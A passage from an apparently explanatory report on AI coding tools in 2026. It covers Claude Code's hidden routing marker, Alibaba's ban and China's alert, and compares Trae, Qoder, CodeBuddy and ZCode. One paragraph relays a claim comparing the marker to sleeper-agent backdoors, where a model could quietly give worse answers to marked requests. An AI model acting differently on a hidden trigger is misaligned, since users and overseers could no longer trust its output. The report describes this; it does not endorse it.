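However, he did not record live traffic. The marked sentence went first to the address the user had chosen, so whether it reached Anthropic depended on the setup. A reseller that forwarded the whole prompt would have passed the marker on to Anthropic. But if a programmer had connected Claude Code to a Chinese company's own model, the request would normally have ended at that company, and Anthropic would not have seen the marker.

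Schmalbach found that the code checked neither for a VPN nor for the user's public IP address, so the frequent press reports that it detected users with a proxy are a little misleading. It would have missed a programmer in Beijing who used a VPN to reach Anthropic's normal address, although Anthropic's rules barred that programmer too. But it would have marked a European manufacturer that sent its requests through a gateway at its Chinese subsidiary's "cn" address.

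### Anthropic's explanation and the removal

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, explained the code in a post on X. He called it "an experiment we launched in March" and said it was intended to stop unauthorised resellers from abusing accounts and to protect against distillation. He wrote that the team had since introduced stronger measures and had been meaning to remove this one for a while.

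His account fits February's accusations and the contents of the lists. His date is slightly off, since The Decoder gives 2 April as the release date of version 2.1.91, the first with the marker. Shihipar may have meant the start of the work rather than its release. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) wrongly suggests that the US government's 12 June restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's newest models may have prompted the experiment. The code was already ten weeks old by then.

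Version 2.1.197, released in the early hours of 1 July, was very probably the first without the tracking code. Shihipar wrote that his team had merged the change and that "tomorrow's release" should complete the removal. Agentpedia identifies that release as 2.1.197, but it relied on the timing and Anthropic's word rather than inspecting the new code, and it notes that the version's public list of changes does not mention the removal. The NVDB's list of affected versions ends at 2.1.196. Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* (2026) says that Anthropic never documented the exact release in which every related part disappeared.

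### Alibaba's ban

On Thursday 2 July, the day after that release, Alibaba told employees in an internal notice that it had added Claude Code to a list of high-risk software because of "back-door risks", and that they could not use it in the office from 10 July. *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026) quoted the notice in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns and which is also a main source for Anthropic's later reply to Beijing. Other outlets confirmed the ban through their own contacts. Yicai's reporter heard of it from people inside Alibaba on 3 July, which may be why some Chinese accounts give that date for the notice. *列入“黑名单”，阿里为什么全面禁用Claude Code？* (陈, 2026) adds that Alibaba recommended its own Qoder as a replacement.

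The published terms name only Claude Code. Guo Tao, an angel investor and AI specialist whom Chen interviewed, spoke of a ban on Claude products in general, but the passages Shen quotes do not describe a ban that broad. It is unclear from them whether an engineer could still have used a Claude model in another company's editor.

Security alone does not explain the ban well. By 2 July Anthropic had probably already released a version without the code, so Alibaba could have told its staff to upgrade. Guo thought the motives were mixed. In his account, Alibaba had previously encouraged employees to use foreign AI tools and paid much of the cost, and its programmers used Claude Code heavily. Then Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation. Anthropic was also marking and blocking Chinese users, refusing them refunds and giving them little chance to appeal. Guo thought this exposed Alibaba's research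 data to leaks and tracing.

The accusation probably mattered a good deal. Reuters had published it only eight days before the notice, and a company accused of using Claude to train its own models would not want its programmers to send Anthropic more evidence of what they were doing. Ordering staff to use its own product, Qoder, also suited Alibaba commercially, whatever its security staff thought of the hidden code. Liu Weiguang, who runs Alibaba's public cloud business, described coding as the company's most important direction for selling tokens, far ahead of advertising or video.

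Alibaba decided on its ban before the official warning, so the warning cannot have caused the ban. The ban is the first explanation for any increase in Qoder use among Alibaba's staff after 10 July.

### The alert of 8 July

The NVDB published its alert on its website and WeChat account on Wednesday 8 July. Yicai's *工信部发布防范AI编程工具Claude Code安全后门隐患的风险提示* (2026) reproduces the three-paragraph text. The NVDB warns of a security back-door risk with serious consequences in Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. It says a built-in monitoring mechanism can send sensitive information to a remote server without the user's consent. The information it lists includes the user's location and what CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) translates as "identity-related identifiers".

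The part about consent is accurate. The release notes for version 2.1.91 did not mention the check, according to The Decoder, and the program showed users nothing about it.

The marker gave only a rough indication of location. The code read the computer's time-zone setting and reduced it to a yes or no, so a visitor in Shanghai whose laptop was still on London time would have appeared to be outside China. Someone in London could also have set off the check by changing the time zone.

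The marker fits the phrase about identity less well. The address check gave the same result for all 147 domains on its list, which included both resellers and internal domains of companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. A match could therefore hint at a user's employer, but the recipient could not tell an Alibaba engineer from a student who had bought cheap access online.

One line in the code that Thereallo published could explain the NVDB's wording. It let Claude Code add a plain sentence with the user's email address next to the date, in the same background information. An email address identifies a person, but this sentence was separate from the hidden marker and did not depend on any Chinese address or time zone. The NVDB did not publish a technical analysis, so it is impossible to tell whether it meant the email address, meant something else, or was describing the marker loosely.

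The alert also covered many more people than those whose requests the code marked. It applied to everyone with an affected version, including those who used Anthropic's normal address and whose date sentence never changed.

### What Beijing told users to do

The NVDB advised organisations and users to check their systems at once and either uninstall any affected version or upgrade to the latest secure version without the back-door code. It also advised them to restrict development tools' outside connections on core business networks and monitor traffic there to prevent leaks of sensitive data.

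The NVDB advised users to uninstall or upgrade Claude Code, but did not ban it. The Chinese verb is 建议, "advise" or "recommend", and the text contains no deadline or penalty and cites no law that users would break by keeping the program. Anyone who had installed version 2.1.197 a week earlier had probably already done what the NVDB asked. By offering the upgrade option, a Chinese ministry's platform was in effect directing people to a newer version of a product that Anthropic did not allow them to use.

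Alibaba's rule was much stricter because it excluded every version. A state-owned company might treat a ministry's advice as an instruction, but the ban would then be the company's own decision.

The advice about outside connections could matter for longer than the list of versions. It covers all development tools on sensitive networks, and most coding agents have to contact a model on someone else's servers. A bank that followed it closely might block OpenAI's Codex as well as Claude Code. It might also hesitate to use a Chinese tool that runs in a public cloud, and prefer one that a supplier can install on the bank's own machines.

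Anthropic did not dispute the version numbers. It replied that the users Beijing was advising to uninstall Claude Code were not supposed to have it, as Chow (2026) reported on 9 July in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*. That reply is consistent with Anthropic's access rules, but it does not address the complaint that the code was secret, or the companies elsewhere that were entitled to use Claude Code and sent their requests through a listed address. Anthropic denied the central charge that the code was a back door and insisted that it had been an anti-abuse experiment, according to McCann (2026), in *China Calls Claude Code a Security Risk Amid Deepening Anthropic-Alibaba Dispute*.

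### Back door or covert marker

A back door usually means a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal access controls, such as a secret administrator account or a program that waits for commands from outside. Penligent, a security company, compared the Claude Code marker with this definition and found no evidence that the marker let anyone run commands, collect files, steal passwords or gain access to the user's machine. It preferred to call the marker a covert channel for classifying the user's environment. Schmalbach, who is developing a coding agent himself, rejected "proven spyware" in favour of "covert route fingerprinting". Thereallo wrote that the feature was "not malicious" in intent, only a strange choice for a tool that requires so much trust.

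People who use the stronger word point to how much access Claude Code has to a computer, which means its users depend on its maker to be open about what it does. LegitMichel777 called the secret transmission "a fundamental violation of user trust" and warned that the same access could be used to control a computer remotely or steal data. That possibility is a good reason to inspect the rest of the program, but it is not evidence that the marker did either.

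The Chinese security firm Antiy gave a different argument for calling the code a back door. Antiy's *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line* compares the date sentence with *Sleeper Agents*, earlier research in which Anthropic and others trained models to behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular year, appeared in the prompt. The marker was part of the text that the model read, so a model could in principle have given worse answers to marked requests, and Anthropic had said in February that it was working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful to distillers. But no one has shown that Claude did so, and the only function anyone has found in the published code is to label the request.

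Anthropic's defence has some force. Resellers and distillers were breaking its rules on a large scale, and companies do not normally publish how they catch fraud. The marker was useful only while it was secret, because a Chinese reseller could have deleted a field that openly identified its requests.

The critics replied that it was not very useful even then. Thereallo pointed out that a determined opponent could change the address, alter the time zone or modify the program, so the easiest people to catch were ordinary developers with unusual setups. Penligent noted that Anthropic's own documentation recommends the same address setting to companies that want to control costs or monitor their staff's use of AI. Schmalbach suggested, as a compromise, that Anthropic could have told users that prompts might contain information about their routing, without publishing the list of domains. That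 would have given away some of the surprise, but much less than having the entire list appear online.

Ordinary users were also divided. The most popular Reddit thread on the subject had about 1,500 upvotes when Agentpedia checked, but only 73 percent of the votes were positive, a low share for a popular post. The top comment mocked the alarm and said that ordinary software collects far more.

"Covert marker" is a better description than "back door" because no one has demonstrated a back door in the published evidence. That evidence covers only the program on the user's computer. According to Malwarebytes, Anthropic had not published a detailed account of the episode by 7 July. It is still unclear whether Anthropic's servers stored the markers, for how long, or whether anyone lost an account because of a marked request.

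## Trae and Qoder: what they do and how they changed in 2026

Trae and Qoder work in the same loop as Claude Code. In July 2026 they differed mainly in how they prepared for a task and how much the programmer supervised it. Qoder wrote its own documentation of a codebase for its agents to consult. Trae made it easy to switch between directing an agent and editing the code by hand.

Adding discount codes to the online shop from the earlier example is a small task that shows the difference. It requires a new database table, a change to the code that calculates invoices, a new field on the checkout page, and tests for all of it.

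### Adding the feature in Trae

In July, Trae consisted of two programs, an IDE and TraeWork. By August, ByteDance was calling the IDE TraeCode in its documentation, according to Verdent, which sells a competing agent. TraeWork, formerly Trae SOLO, handled documents and data but also had a mode for writing code.

The IDE had two modes. In IDE mode, the programmer wrote code and kept the agent in a side panel. In SOLO mode, which ByteDance introduced in July 2025, the agent operated the editor, terminal and browser while the programmer watched. In its announcement, TRAE promised that SOLO would deliver features "without human intervention".

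The programmer has many chances to intervene, according to Trae's changelog for 2025. In Plan mode, the agent would first list the steps for adding discount codes and then work through them as tasks. The programmer could send a correction along the way, for example that customers may use only one code per order. The programmer also chooses whether to approve each command by hand, let the agent run only commands on an approved list, let it run everything except those on a blocked list, or let it run everything. Trae warns about commands it classes as high-risk and asks again before deleting a file.

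When the agent finishes, a tool called Diff View collects its edits in one place. The programmer can review all of them, only the latest, or none. A programmer who dislikes how the agent rounded a discount, for example, can switch to IDE mode and fix that line. For bigger jobs, Max Mode allows up to 200 rounds of tool calls and a context window of up to 200,000 tokens, or 272,000 with GPT-5.

TraeWork's Code Mode ran the task in a cloud environment instead and sent the result to GitHub for review. Verdent recommended it for clearly bounded tasks that end in a set of changes someone can check. In its August guide, Verdent advised against giving an agent tasks that need passwords for live systems. Verdent competes with ByteDance, but this advice would also apply to Verdent's own product.

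Checking takes time, which may explain some figures ByteDance gave in August. AI wrote more than 90 percent of an internal team's code, at least ten times as fast as a person, but each employee completed only 1.6 times as many requests, according to 新浪网's *字节跳动AI编程工具Trae打破模型开发局限？* (2026). Those numbers are consistent if writing code used to take a little under half of the team's time and nothing else got faster. In that case, even a perfect coding agent would not quite have doubled the team's output.

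### Two editions with different models

ByteDance publishes a Chinese and an international edition of Trae. The Chinese edition offers ByteDance's Doubao models and DeepSeek's models. By May 2026 it also included M2.7 from the start-up MiniMax, according to MiniMax's documentation. *Trae*, an index of stories about the tool on the Chinese news site DoNews, records that ByteDance added a Doubao model for agentic programming in November 2025 and the Doubao 2.0 family in February 2026.

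Users can also add a model with their own API key. Trae sends a test request to the supplier and adds the model if the connection works. Tencent Cloud's *TRAE* (2026), a guide updated six days after Beijing's warning, explains how to connect Tencent's model subscription to Trae. Tencent's own CodeBuddy competes with Trae, but the company can still earn subscription money from programmers who prefer ByteDance's editor.

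By March 2025 Trae's international edition gave free access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, a strong attraction at the time. ByteDance later added OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2. The edition's operator is a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, so it falls under the ownership rule that Anthropic announced in September 2025. Trae was therefore a poor substitute for programmers in China who used Claude Code mainly for the Claude model.

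### The Trae Agent paper and its benchmark record

In 2025 ByteDance's researchers also built Trae Agent, an open-source program that repairs bugs. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench. Their main idea was to have the program make several attempts at each bug and submit only the best one.

Gao and Tian (2025), in *Trae Achieves #1 on SWE-bench Verified*, describe the tools for a single attempt. The agent could edit files, run any command and search a "code knowledge graph", a map of how the parts of the codebase relate to each other. *Trae Agent* (2025), the research paper, treats the whole task as a search for the best solution, in three stages:

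1. Generation: a coding agent produces several candidate patches (proposed changes to the code).
2. Pruning: the system discards weak candidates. A testing agent picks out existing tests that should still pass after the repair, which helps to expose patches that break something else.
3. Selection: a third agent examines the remaining patches and chooses one by voting.

The May 2025 version used two forms of voting, according to ZenML's *AI-Powered Automated Issue Resolution Achieving State-of-the-Art Performance on SWE-bench* (2025). One compared the patches as code, and the other had the selecting agent choose several times and counted its choices. For the discount codes, one attempt might subtract the discount before tax and another after it. If the existing tests accepted both, the selector would have to read the codebase to find out which the shop needs.

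The May version solved 70.6 percent of the problems and took first place. The paper reports a later first place with 75.20 percent, scored on one submitted patch per problem. In experiments with three language models, the method beat four other ways of combining several attempts by an average of 10.22 percent.

These results are weak evidence about Trae in China. The May version combined three American models, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, and TRAE's blog credits another, Claude 4, for a later first place. Trae's 2025 changelog also doesn't mention the commercial IDE generating and comparing several patches for an ordinary request.

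Cost is one reason not to. If a single attempt uses $3 worth of tokens, as in the earlier example, ten attempts cost $30 before any testing or voting. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) used Trae Agent with this feature switched off because it was so expensive. It also pointed out a weakness in the method: Trae Agent consulted the existing tests only when ranking finished patches, not while writing them.

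Later researchers tried to keep the benefit while using less computation. *EET* (2026) stops attempts early when they do not need to continue, both when Trae Agent generates patches and when it selects among them. Its experiments used GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. *SWE-Replay* (2026) cites evidence that repeated attempts by a smaller model often find more correct solutions than one attempt by a larger model. That is encouraging for Chinese companies without a model as strong as Claude, although they also have less computing power for extra attempts.

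The benchmark has lost much of its value for comparing new tools. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey from November, describes harder successors such as SWE-bench Pro and SWE-Lancer, whose tasks take longer and involve more complicated codebases. A 2025 record on the older test now mostly shows that ByteDance could build a competitive harness when it had access to the best models.

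### What Trae sends to ByteDance

ByteDance explained its handling of data in August 2025. The table follows TRAE's explanation, which applies to individual users of the international edition.

| Data | What ByteDance does with it | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Project files | Uploads them temporarily to build an index, then deletes the text and keeps embeddings (numerical representations used for searching) and metadata | Put files on an ignore list |
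| Chats, including code in them | May store them and use them for analytics, product improvement and model training | Turn on Privacy Mode |
| Telemetry for analytics and product improvement | Collects it by default | Turn on Privacy Mode |
| Telemetry for basic functions and performance | Collects some of it even in Privacy Mode | No setting given |

TRAE's *Privacy Policy* (2025) adds that ByteDance passes chat inputs to the language models' suppliers and keeps a user's content for as long as the account exists. Other companies in the ByteDance group may also process the data. The servers are in the United States, Singapore and Malaysia. Programmers in China have a separate edition, so these terms don't show how their code is handled.

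In March 2025 the security company Unit 221B intercepted network traffic from a Mac version of Trae. According to Unit 221B's *Unveiling Trae*, the program contacted at least five ByteDance domains and sent telemetry about every 30 seconds, even when nobody was using it. It also sent a hardware-based identifier that stayed the same after a reinstallation. On the computer itself, Trae's components passed complete files to each other. Unit 221B could not tell whether any of that code left the computer with the telemetry, because the outgoing data was compressed or encrypted.

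In a second test, in July 2025, a GitHub user called segmentationf4u1t switched Trae's telemetry off and kept measuring its traffic. Trae still contacted ByteDance's servers about 500 times in seven minutes and sent roughly 26 megabytes, Neowin's *ByteDance's VS Code fork Trae is a resource hog* reported. The user also said that moderators had silenced him on Trae's Discord server for raising the subject.

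ByteDance replied that the switch controlled only the telemetry of the underlying VS Code framework, and it changed the settings page to explain that Trae's other tools would keep sending data. Windows Central's *ByteDance clarifies concerns over Trae, its fork of Microsoft’s Visual Studio Code* asked which tools these were, but had received no answer by the time it was updated. The Trae team also said that the data it collected did not involve users' privacy and that it would improve the telemetry. The Discord muting came from a filter against cryptocurrency talk, which reacted to the word "tokens".

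The reply explained why the switch had not worked as users expected, but also confirmed that the old label was misleading. The privacy claim is less convincing, because a permanent hardware identifier can link months of activity to one computer. Privacy Mode, which ByteDance had added by the time of its August explanation, was a bigger improvement.

Trae's identifier was far more precise than the marker in Claude Code, which could distinguish only eight combinations of address and time zone. ByteDance disclosed in its privacy policy that it assigned users a device ID, while Anthropic did not disclose the marker. Both tests examined international versions from 2025, so they are poor evidence about the Chinese edition of July 2026. Still, a programmer who left Claude Code to avoid sending identifying data had no good reason to assume that Trae sent less.

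### Trae for companies

The enterprise edition has much stricter data terms. On Trae's enterprise page, ByteDance promises never to store a customer's code on its servers or use it for training. It also advertises indexing of up to 100,000 files and 150 million lines of code. Managers can limit spending and use a dashboard to see each member's activity and the share of code that AI generated. Employees can use the full IDE or add a Trae plugin to their existing editor.

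ByteDance says more than 70 percent of developers at one customer, the Chinese payments company Huifu, used Trae at the peak. It also cites the mobile team of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, which raised the share of its code covered by tests from under 10 percent to over 90. ByteDance owns Douyin, so the team is not an independent customer.

Code still goes to ByteDance's machines for processing, despite the promise not to store it. The enterprise page mentions processors reserved for business customers, but not a version that runs on a company's own servers. This could matter to a bank or ministry that followed the NVDB's advice on core networks.

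The open-source Trae Agent is more flexible. According to minims.cn's *Trae Agent 源码深入研究*, its licence lets anyone use and modify it, and it can connect to Ollama, a program for running open-weight models locally. A company could therefore keep both the agent and the model on its own hardware. But the agent is a command-line program without the IDE or the management features, and the company would have to maintain it.

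### ByteDance reorganises Trae

On 24 August 2026 ByteDance moved the teams behind Trae and Coze, its platform for building agents, into the organisation that runs Doubao. The next day it released Doubao Work, an office agent. At that point Doubao Work seemed clearly intended for office work, and Trae's IDE and command-line tool for programmers.

The division lasted about six weeks. On 9 October ByteDance merged TraeWork and TraeCode into a single Trae for desktop, web and mobile. 凤凰网's *字节TraeWork与TraeCode合并，打造全链路开发平台* (2026) describes an Agent mode that coordinates several agents across different projects and an IDE mode for detailed editing and debugging. Trae keeps code, documents, slides and videos in one collection. ByteDance released the new version in stages. It closed the separate TraeWork service on 23 October, according to TechNode's *ByteDance merges TraeWork and TraeCode into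 unified TRAE platform* (2026). DoNews reported that Trae's former head, Shi Yang, had left to found an office-AI company.

The merger could save the programmer working on the discount codes some copying between programs. The agent and the editor now share one project, so the programmer no longer needs a second program to prepare the instructions for the shop's staff. With permission, Trae can also read the requirements from a document in Feishu, ByteDance's workplace software, write the code and tests, and report progress back to Feishu.

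DoNews' *实测新版TRAE* (2026) begins with a user's complaint that the new version of Trae opened in Agent mode. He had to switch to the IDE and select his project again each time, and he found no clear setting to change the default. He asked ByteDance to give people who only wanted the IDE a choice.

The same article questions whether the combined product has a clear purpose. Its reviewers asked Trae and Doubao Work to build a small dashboard from 12 invented pieces of employee feedback. Doubao Work took 3 minutes 45 seconds and Trae took 19 minutes 25 seconds. In a second round, the reviewers asked for changes, which took Doubao Work 4 minutes and Trae about 18 minutes. Both dashboards passed the reviewers' checks. Trae had also tested its own dashboard in a browser and fixed a missing label. The timings are only a rough guide because the task was small and each round was run once, but they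 suggest that office workers have little reason to choose Trae for simple jobs. The reviewers thought its development tools might be more useful in a project that needed months of changes.

ByteDance was due to turn Trae accounts into joint accounts for Doubao and Feishu, two of its other products, from 18 November, automatically creating one for anyone who had none, according to DoNews' *TRAE账号将于11月18日自动升级为豆包飞书账号*. The notice is machine-written, so its details may be unreliable. If they are right, the number of registered accounts after that date is a poor guide to how many people chose Trae.

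On 30 November ByteDance upgraded Trae's personal assistant for developers, which had until then run on the user's computer. 新浪网's *字节跳动TRAE宝2.0发布！开发者AI个人助理* (2026) reports that it now works in the cloud and takes instructions from a phone. A programmer on the train could ask for the discount codes and check the result later. This reduces privacy, because an assistant that works while the laptop is closed needs the relevant files on a server.

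### Qoder's documentation of the codebase

Alibaba built Qoder on its experience with Tongyi Lingma, and the two products still shared features in 2026. Alibaba Cloud's *Repo Wiki* (2026), updated in March, describes Lingma's test version of Repo Wiki, the feature that most distinguishes Qoder from Trae.

Repo Wiki reads a codebase and writes a structured guide to it. Qoder's *Repo Wiki* says the guide covers the architecture, how the modules relate to each other, and the business processes the code carries out. For the online shop, the guide might explain which module calculates prices, which other modules call it, and what happens between a customer's click and the final invoice. Qoder's agents can then consult the guide instead of working this out for every task.

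The guide needs updating as programmers change the code. Qoder detects where the two differ, and the user can regenerate only the affected parts. Programmers can also correct the text by hand and synchronise their changes. This is an advantage over embeddings, which people cannot read or correct. But an unnoticed mistake in the guide could mislead the agents in every later task.

Qoder's *Knowledge Engine* combines the guide with other sources, including "Knowledge Cards" that condense information about a project. Qoder also stores memories of earlier conversations. Alibaba says this makes answers more accurate and reduces the credits users spend. The saving is plausible, since an agent directed to the relevant files reads fewer of them and uses fewer tokens, but Alibaba gives no measurements.

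In July, Repo Wiki was limited to 10,000 files per project and worked only with Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code. For larger projects, Qoder recommended excluding less important folders. Qoder advertised codebase analysis of up to 100,000 files on its website, so in a very large project the agents could search code that Repo Wiki did not cover.

### Adding the same feature in Qoder

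Qoder had two workspaces in mid-2026, according to its *Introduction*. Developers could use Editor to write code with AI help, or Quest to hand whole tasks to the AI. By November, Quest had its own window, and Qoder's documentation summed up its approach as "Define the goal. Review the result."

To add discount codes, the programmer opens Quest, describes the feature and chooses either Agent mode, in which one agent does everything, or Experts mode, in which several agents work in parallel. Alibaba recommends Experts mode for work that spans the database, the server and the web page, as discount codes would. The programmer cannot change the mode once the task has started.

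With the spec-driven option switched on, Qoder shows a specification in a separate panel. The agents then write the code, and the task's status shows whether they are still running, need an answer, have finished or have hit an error. A board collects tasks from all projects, so the programmer can start another job while the agents work. Qoder's website listed 26 hours as the longest possible run. It also listed over a million developers worldwide in June, far fewer than the 5 million users reported in July, so at least one figure is out of date or counts something different.

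After the run, Qoder lists every modified file. The programmer might accept the new database table and invoice code but reject the change to the checkout page. Qoder can then record the accepted changes in Git or open a pull request, which asks colleagues to review them. Editing and resending an earlier message returns the files to their state before the conversation, so a programmer used to chatbots could lose an afternoon's work just by rewording an instruction.

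The two tools would probably produce similar code for a small shop. Qoder's preparation should help more in an old system that no one fully remembers, where finding the right files is harder than changing them. Trae's arrangement suits programmers who expect to change their minds halfway through and want to edit the code themselves.

### Qoder's models, data and new versions

Qoder users can choose a model for each task or connect another with a custom API key. In January 2026, a software directory's entry, *What is Qoder?*, still listed Claude, GPT and Gemini among its models. Such directories are often out of date, and Anthropic's ownership rule had excluded Alibaba four months earlier. As with Trae, programmers could not rely on Qoder for continued access to Claude.

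Like any agent that uses a hosted model, Qoder has to send the model the user's request and the relevant code. Users can exclude folders from the index, but Alibaba's documentation suggests this for staying under the file limit, not for protecting privacy. By November, Qoder's product overview listed company controls over member access, model choice and audits. The overview does not specify how long Alibaba keeps prompts, whether it trains on them or whether a company can run the service on its own servers, so a cautious buyer would need the contract to cover these points.

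In June Alibaba advertised Qoder as a desktop program, a command-line tool and a plugin for the JetBrains editors. By November it had added a new Qoder app, agents that run in the cloud, and a kit for building Qoder's agents into other software. Another product, QoderWake, creates "digital employees" with continuing responsibilities. One might check the online shop every night for expired discount codes.

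Alibaba combined its office product QoderWork with Wukong, which came from its workplace app DingTalk, and MuleRun, an agent product for foreign markets. The result is Qianwen office, which uses the Qwen models' Chinese name. Chen Yusen, DingTalk's new chief executive, leads it. Alibaba began a small, invitation-only test on 27 July, with web and DingTalk versions still to come, according to 钛媒体.

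Qoder itself remained a separate tool for programmers. The change mainly affects the statistics, because no later figure is directly comparable to the 7.88 million visits that Analysys recorded for QoderWork in June. If people moved to Qianwen office after July, QoderWork's traffic would fall even if Alibaba had lost no users.

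## CodeBuddy and ZCode: what they do and how they changed in 2026

Tencent's CodeBuddy was an established product when Beijing issued its warning. Zhipu had launched ZCode only a week earlier as the official harness for GLM-5.2. It offered free tokens and larger quotas, which could have attracted programmers in July even without the warning. In September, Zhipu had a privacy scandal of its own after a blogger found that ZCode was packaging entire projects to send to the cloud.

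### Three forms of CodeBuddy

Tencent Cloud's *Overview*, a product guide updated in March 2026, describes three versions of CodeBuddy: a plugin, an IDE and a command-line tool. The plugin works inside editors such as VS Code and Xcode, and in the program developers use to build small apps for WeChat. It suits programmers who want to write most of the code themselves. The command-line tool, CodeBuddy Code, is for experienced developers and people who maintain servers. Tencent recommends the IDE to programmers, product managers, designers and beginners.

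GMT8 Press (2025) reported on 9 September 2025 that Tencent had released CodeBuddy Code and opened the IDE to public testing. This supports the idea that the conflicting launch dates for CodeBuddy refer to different products, first an assistant and then an agent in 2025.

A programmer adding discount codes to the online shop could use the CodeBuddy plugin in a familiar editor. It would suggest the next lines of the invoice calculation, generate code across several files, write unit tests (small tests of individual functions) and review the result. The Next Web also lists debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

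In the IDE, the shop's product manager could start before any code existed. CodeBuddy turns a plain-language description into a requirements document, and a hand-drawn sketch of the checkout page into a detailed design. It can then convert the design into code, connect a database and put a test version online. Tencent calls the resulting code "maintainable" but gives no evidence.

By mid-2026 the command-line tool was highly configurable. Slashdot's directory entry, *CodeBuddy Description*, lists custom agents, plugins and hooks, which are actions that run automatically at set points in a task. CodeBuddy Code also runs inside other companies' editors through a shared protocol, according to Zed's *Codebuddy Code*. Programmers can therefore try Tencent's agent without switching editors, much as they can with Claude Code.

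### CodeBuddy's models and the 200 languages

In September 2025, CodeBuddy's Chinese edition ran on DeepSeek's models, while the international edition offered GPT and Gemini. Tencent Cloud also says CodeBuddy is based on Tencent's own Hunyuan code model. Like Trae, CodeBuddy is a different product in China than it is abroad, so a good review of the international edition may largely reflect the quality of an American model.

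The Next Web says CodeBuddy supports more than 200 programming languages. Tencent's guide says there are "theoretically no restrictions" and names about twenty, including Python, Java and Rust. Neither claim means much, because a language model can attempt any language that appeared in its training data, but usually does much better in common ones than in rare ones. A bank with old programs in an obscure language would have to test CodeBuddy on its own code.

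### How CodeBuddy's core ended up in WorkBuddy

WorkBuddy, Tencent's agent for office workers, uses the same core as CodeBuddy. Wang Shengjie, who was its first product manager and wrote its first line of code, told 数智前线 that he had the idea in early January 2026. He wanted an equivalent of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for people who do not program, initially for Tencent's own staff. He planned to connect it to the company's documents, email and internal knowledge base.

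Liu Yi, the vice-president responsible for both products, said his team had spent more than two years on coding tools before it had a "coding agent core" that could work reliably for long periods. The team then built that core into WorkBuddy. Liu thought many competitors' office agents performed poorly because their makers had built them on the open-source agent OpenClaw. He has a commercial interest in this comparison, but the approach is sensible because office agents, like coding agents, have to read files, run programs and check results. If the shop's accountant asked how much each discount code had cost last month, the agent could write a short program to add up the invoices without the accountant needing to see the code.

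WorkBuddy did not replace CodeBuddy. When 数智前线 asked Wang whether WorkBuddy would have more users in the long run, he answered "not necessarily" and said developers would certainly keep using CodeBuddy. Another Tencent employee said CodeBuddy earned more at that stage, because many companies were still testing whether WorkBuddy was worth the cost of its tokens. More traffic to WorkBuddy is therefore not evidence that programmers left Claude Code for Tencent.

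### What CodeBuddy reads

The plugin reads all the code visible in the editor window to suggest completions, according to Tencent Cloud's *Product Strengths*. Programmers can also use special commands to give it access to the whole project. When the model runs on Tencent's servers, that code has to leave the programmer's computer. Simple completion sends relatively little code, but an agent looking for every place where the shop calculates a price may send dozens of files.

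A company that wants to keep its code in-house may be able to run CodeBuddy on its own machines. Vibe Coding Hub, a directory of coding tools, lists private deployment and custom knowledge bases for the enterprise version. The directory is not a reliable source, however, because the same entry lists "95%+ code accuracy" for CodeBuddy without naming a test. A bank following the NVDB's advice on core networks should ask Tencent for the terms in writing, including which model it would supply for private deployment.

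### ZCode before July 2026

Zhipu released an early version of ZCode in late 2025, before the official launch. It was a lightweight editor called Z Code, in which programmers could switch between Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, according to Pandaily's *Zhipu AI Launches Lightweight AI Code Editor Z Code*. The program was then largely a shared front end for American agents. A Product Hunt user who had tried the first version called the July release a "massive leap forward".

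On 1 July 2026 Zhipu relaunched it as ZCode, with an agent designed for GLM-5.2. According to MCP Directory's *ZCode vs Claude Code*, Zhipu shipped fixes and features almost every day in the first week, and the Linux version was still a beta.

Until then, Zhipu had encouraged its customers to use Anthropic's Claude Code. In July 2025 *New Released*, Zhipu's log of its models, advertised GLM-4.5 as offering one-click compatibility with Claude Code. Programmers could pay Zhipu for the model and still work in Claude Code. In China this setup would normally have triggered Claude Code's hidden marker, because the address of Zhipu's Chinese service ends in "cn".

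These customers could follow Beijing's advice more easily than anyone else, since they could replace the harness and keep the model. Zhipu also made switching simple. Dragos writes in *ZCode AI Review 2026* that ZCode copies a project's Claude Code instructions into its own instruction file during setup and gives access to Claude Code's plugin marketplace. He earns a commission from readers who buy through his links, but he is describing the setup factually here. A programmer who wanted the Claude model itself would have given up much more by switching to GLM.

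### Free tokens and larger quotas

Shen (2026) reports in *Zhipu AI’s new tool turns GLM-5.2 into agent amid Anthropic rivalry* that Zhipu offered new ZCode users 5 million free tokens and raised existing subscribers' quotas by 50 percent. The 5 million was a daily limit, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI launches ZCode to challenge Claude Code and OpenAI Codex*, which describes a five-day trial with up to 25 million tokens in total. The bug fix in the earlier example used a million input tokens, so the daily allowance would cover about five such fixes.

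The larger quota was due to last through July. By November, Dragos could no longer find it in the official documentation, although new users still got the five-day trial. These offers would make any surge in ZCode accounts in July hard to interpret.

### From requirements to documentation

ZCode puts a file manager, terminal, browser and agent in one window. *Z.ai Debuts ZCode to Compete With GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Anthropic* describes an agent that plans a project, changes the code, runs tests and moves on to the next task with limited help. The programmer can follow a long session from a phone.

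To add the discount codes, the programmer attaches the shop's requirements and chooses how much freedom to give the agent. Dragos lists five settings, which range from asking before every change to acting with almost complete freedom. In Plan mode, the agent proposes steps and waits for approval before editing files.

The programmer can also set a goal, such as "add discount codes, keep all tests passing and explain the feature in the manual". The agent then works in rounds until it finds evidence in the changed files, test results and command output that it has finished. It cannot declare success while any item on its list is unfinished. The goal remains if the programmer closes the session.

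This check is only as good as the goal and the tests. The agent can confirm that the manual has a new section on discount codes, but the section may describe them wrongly. Dragos recommends trying the goal feature on a very small task first.

### What a million tokens allows

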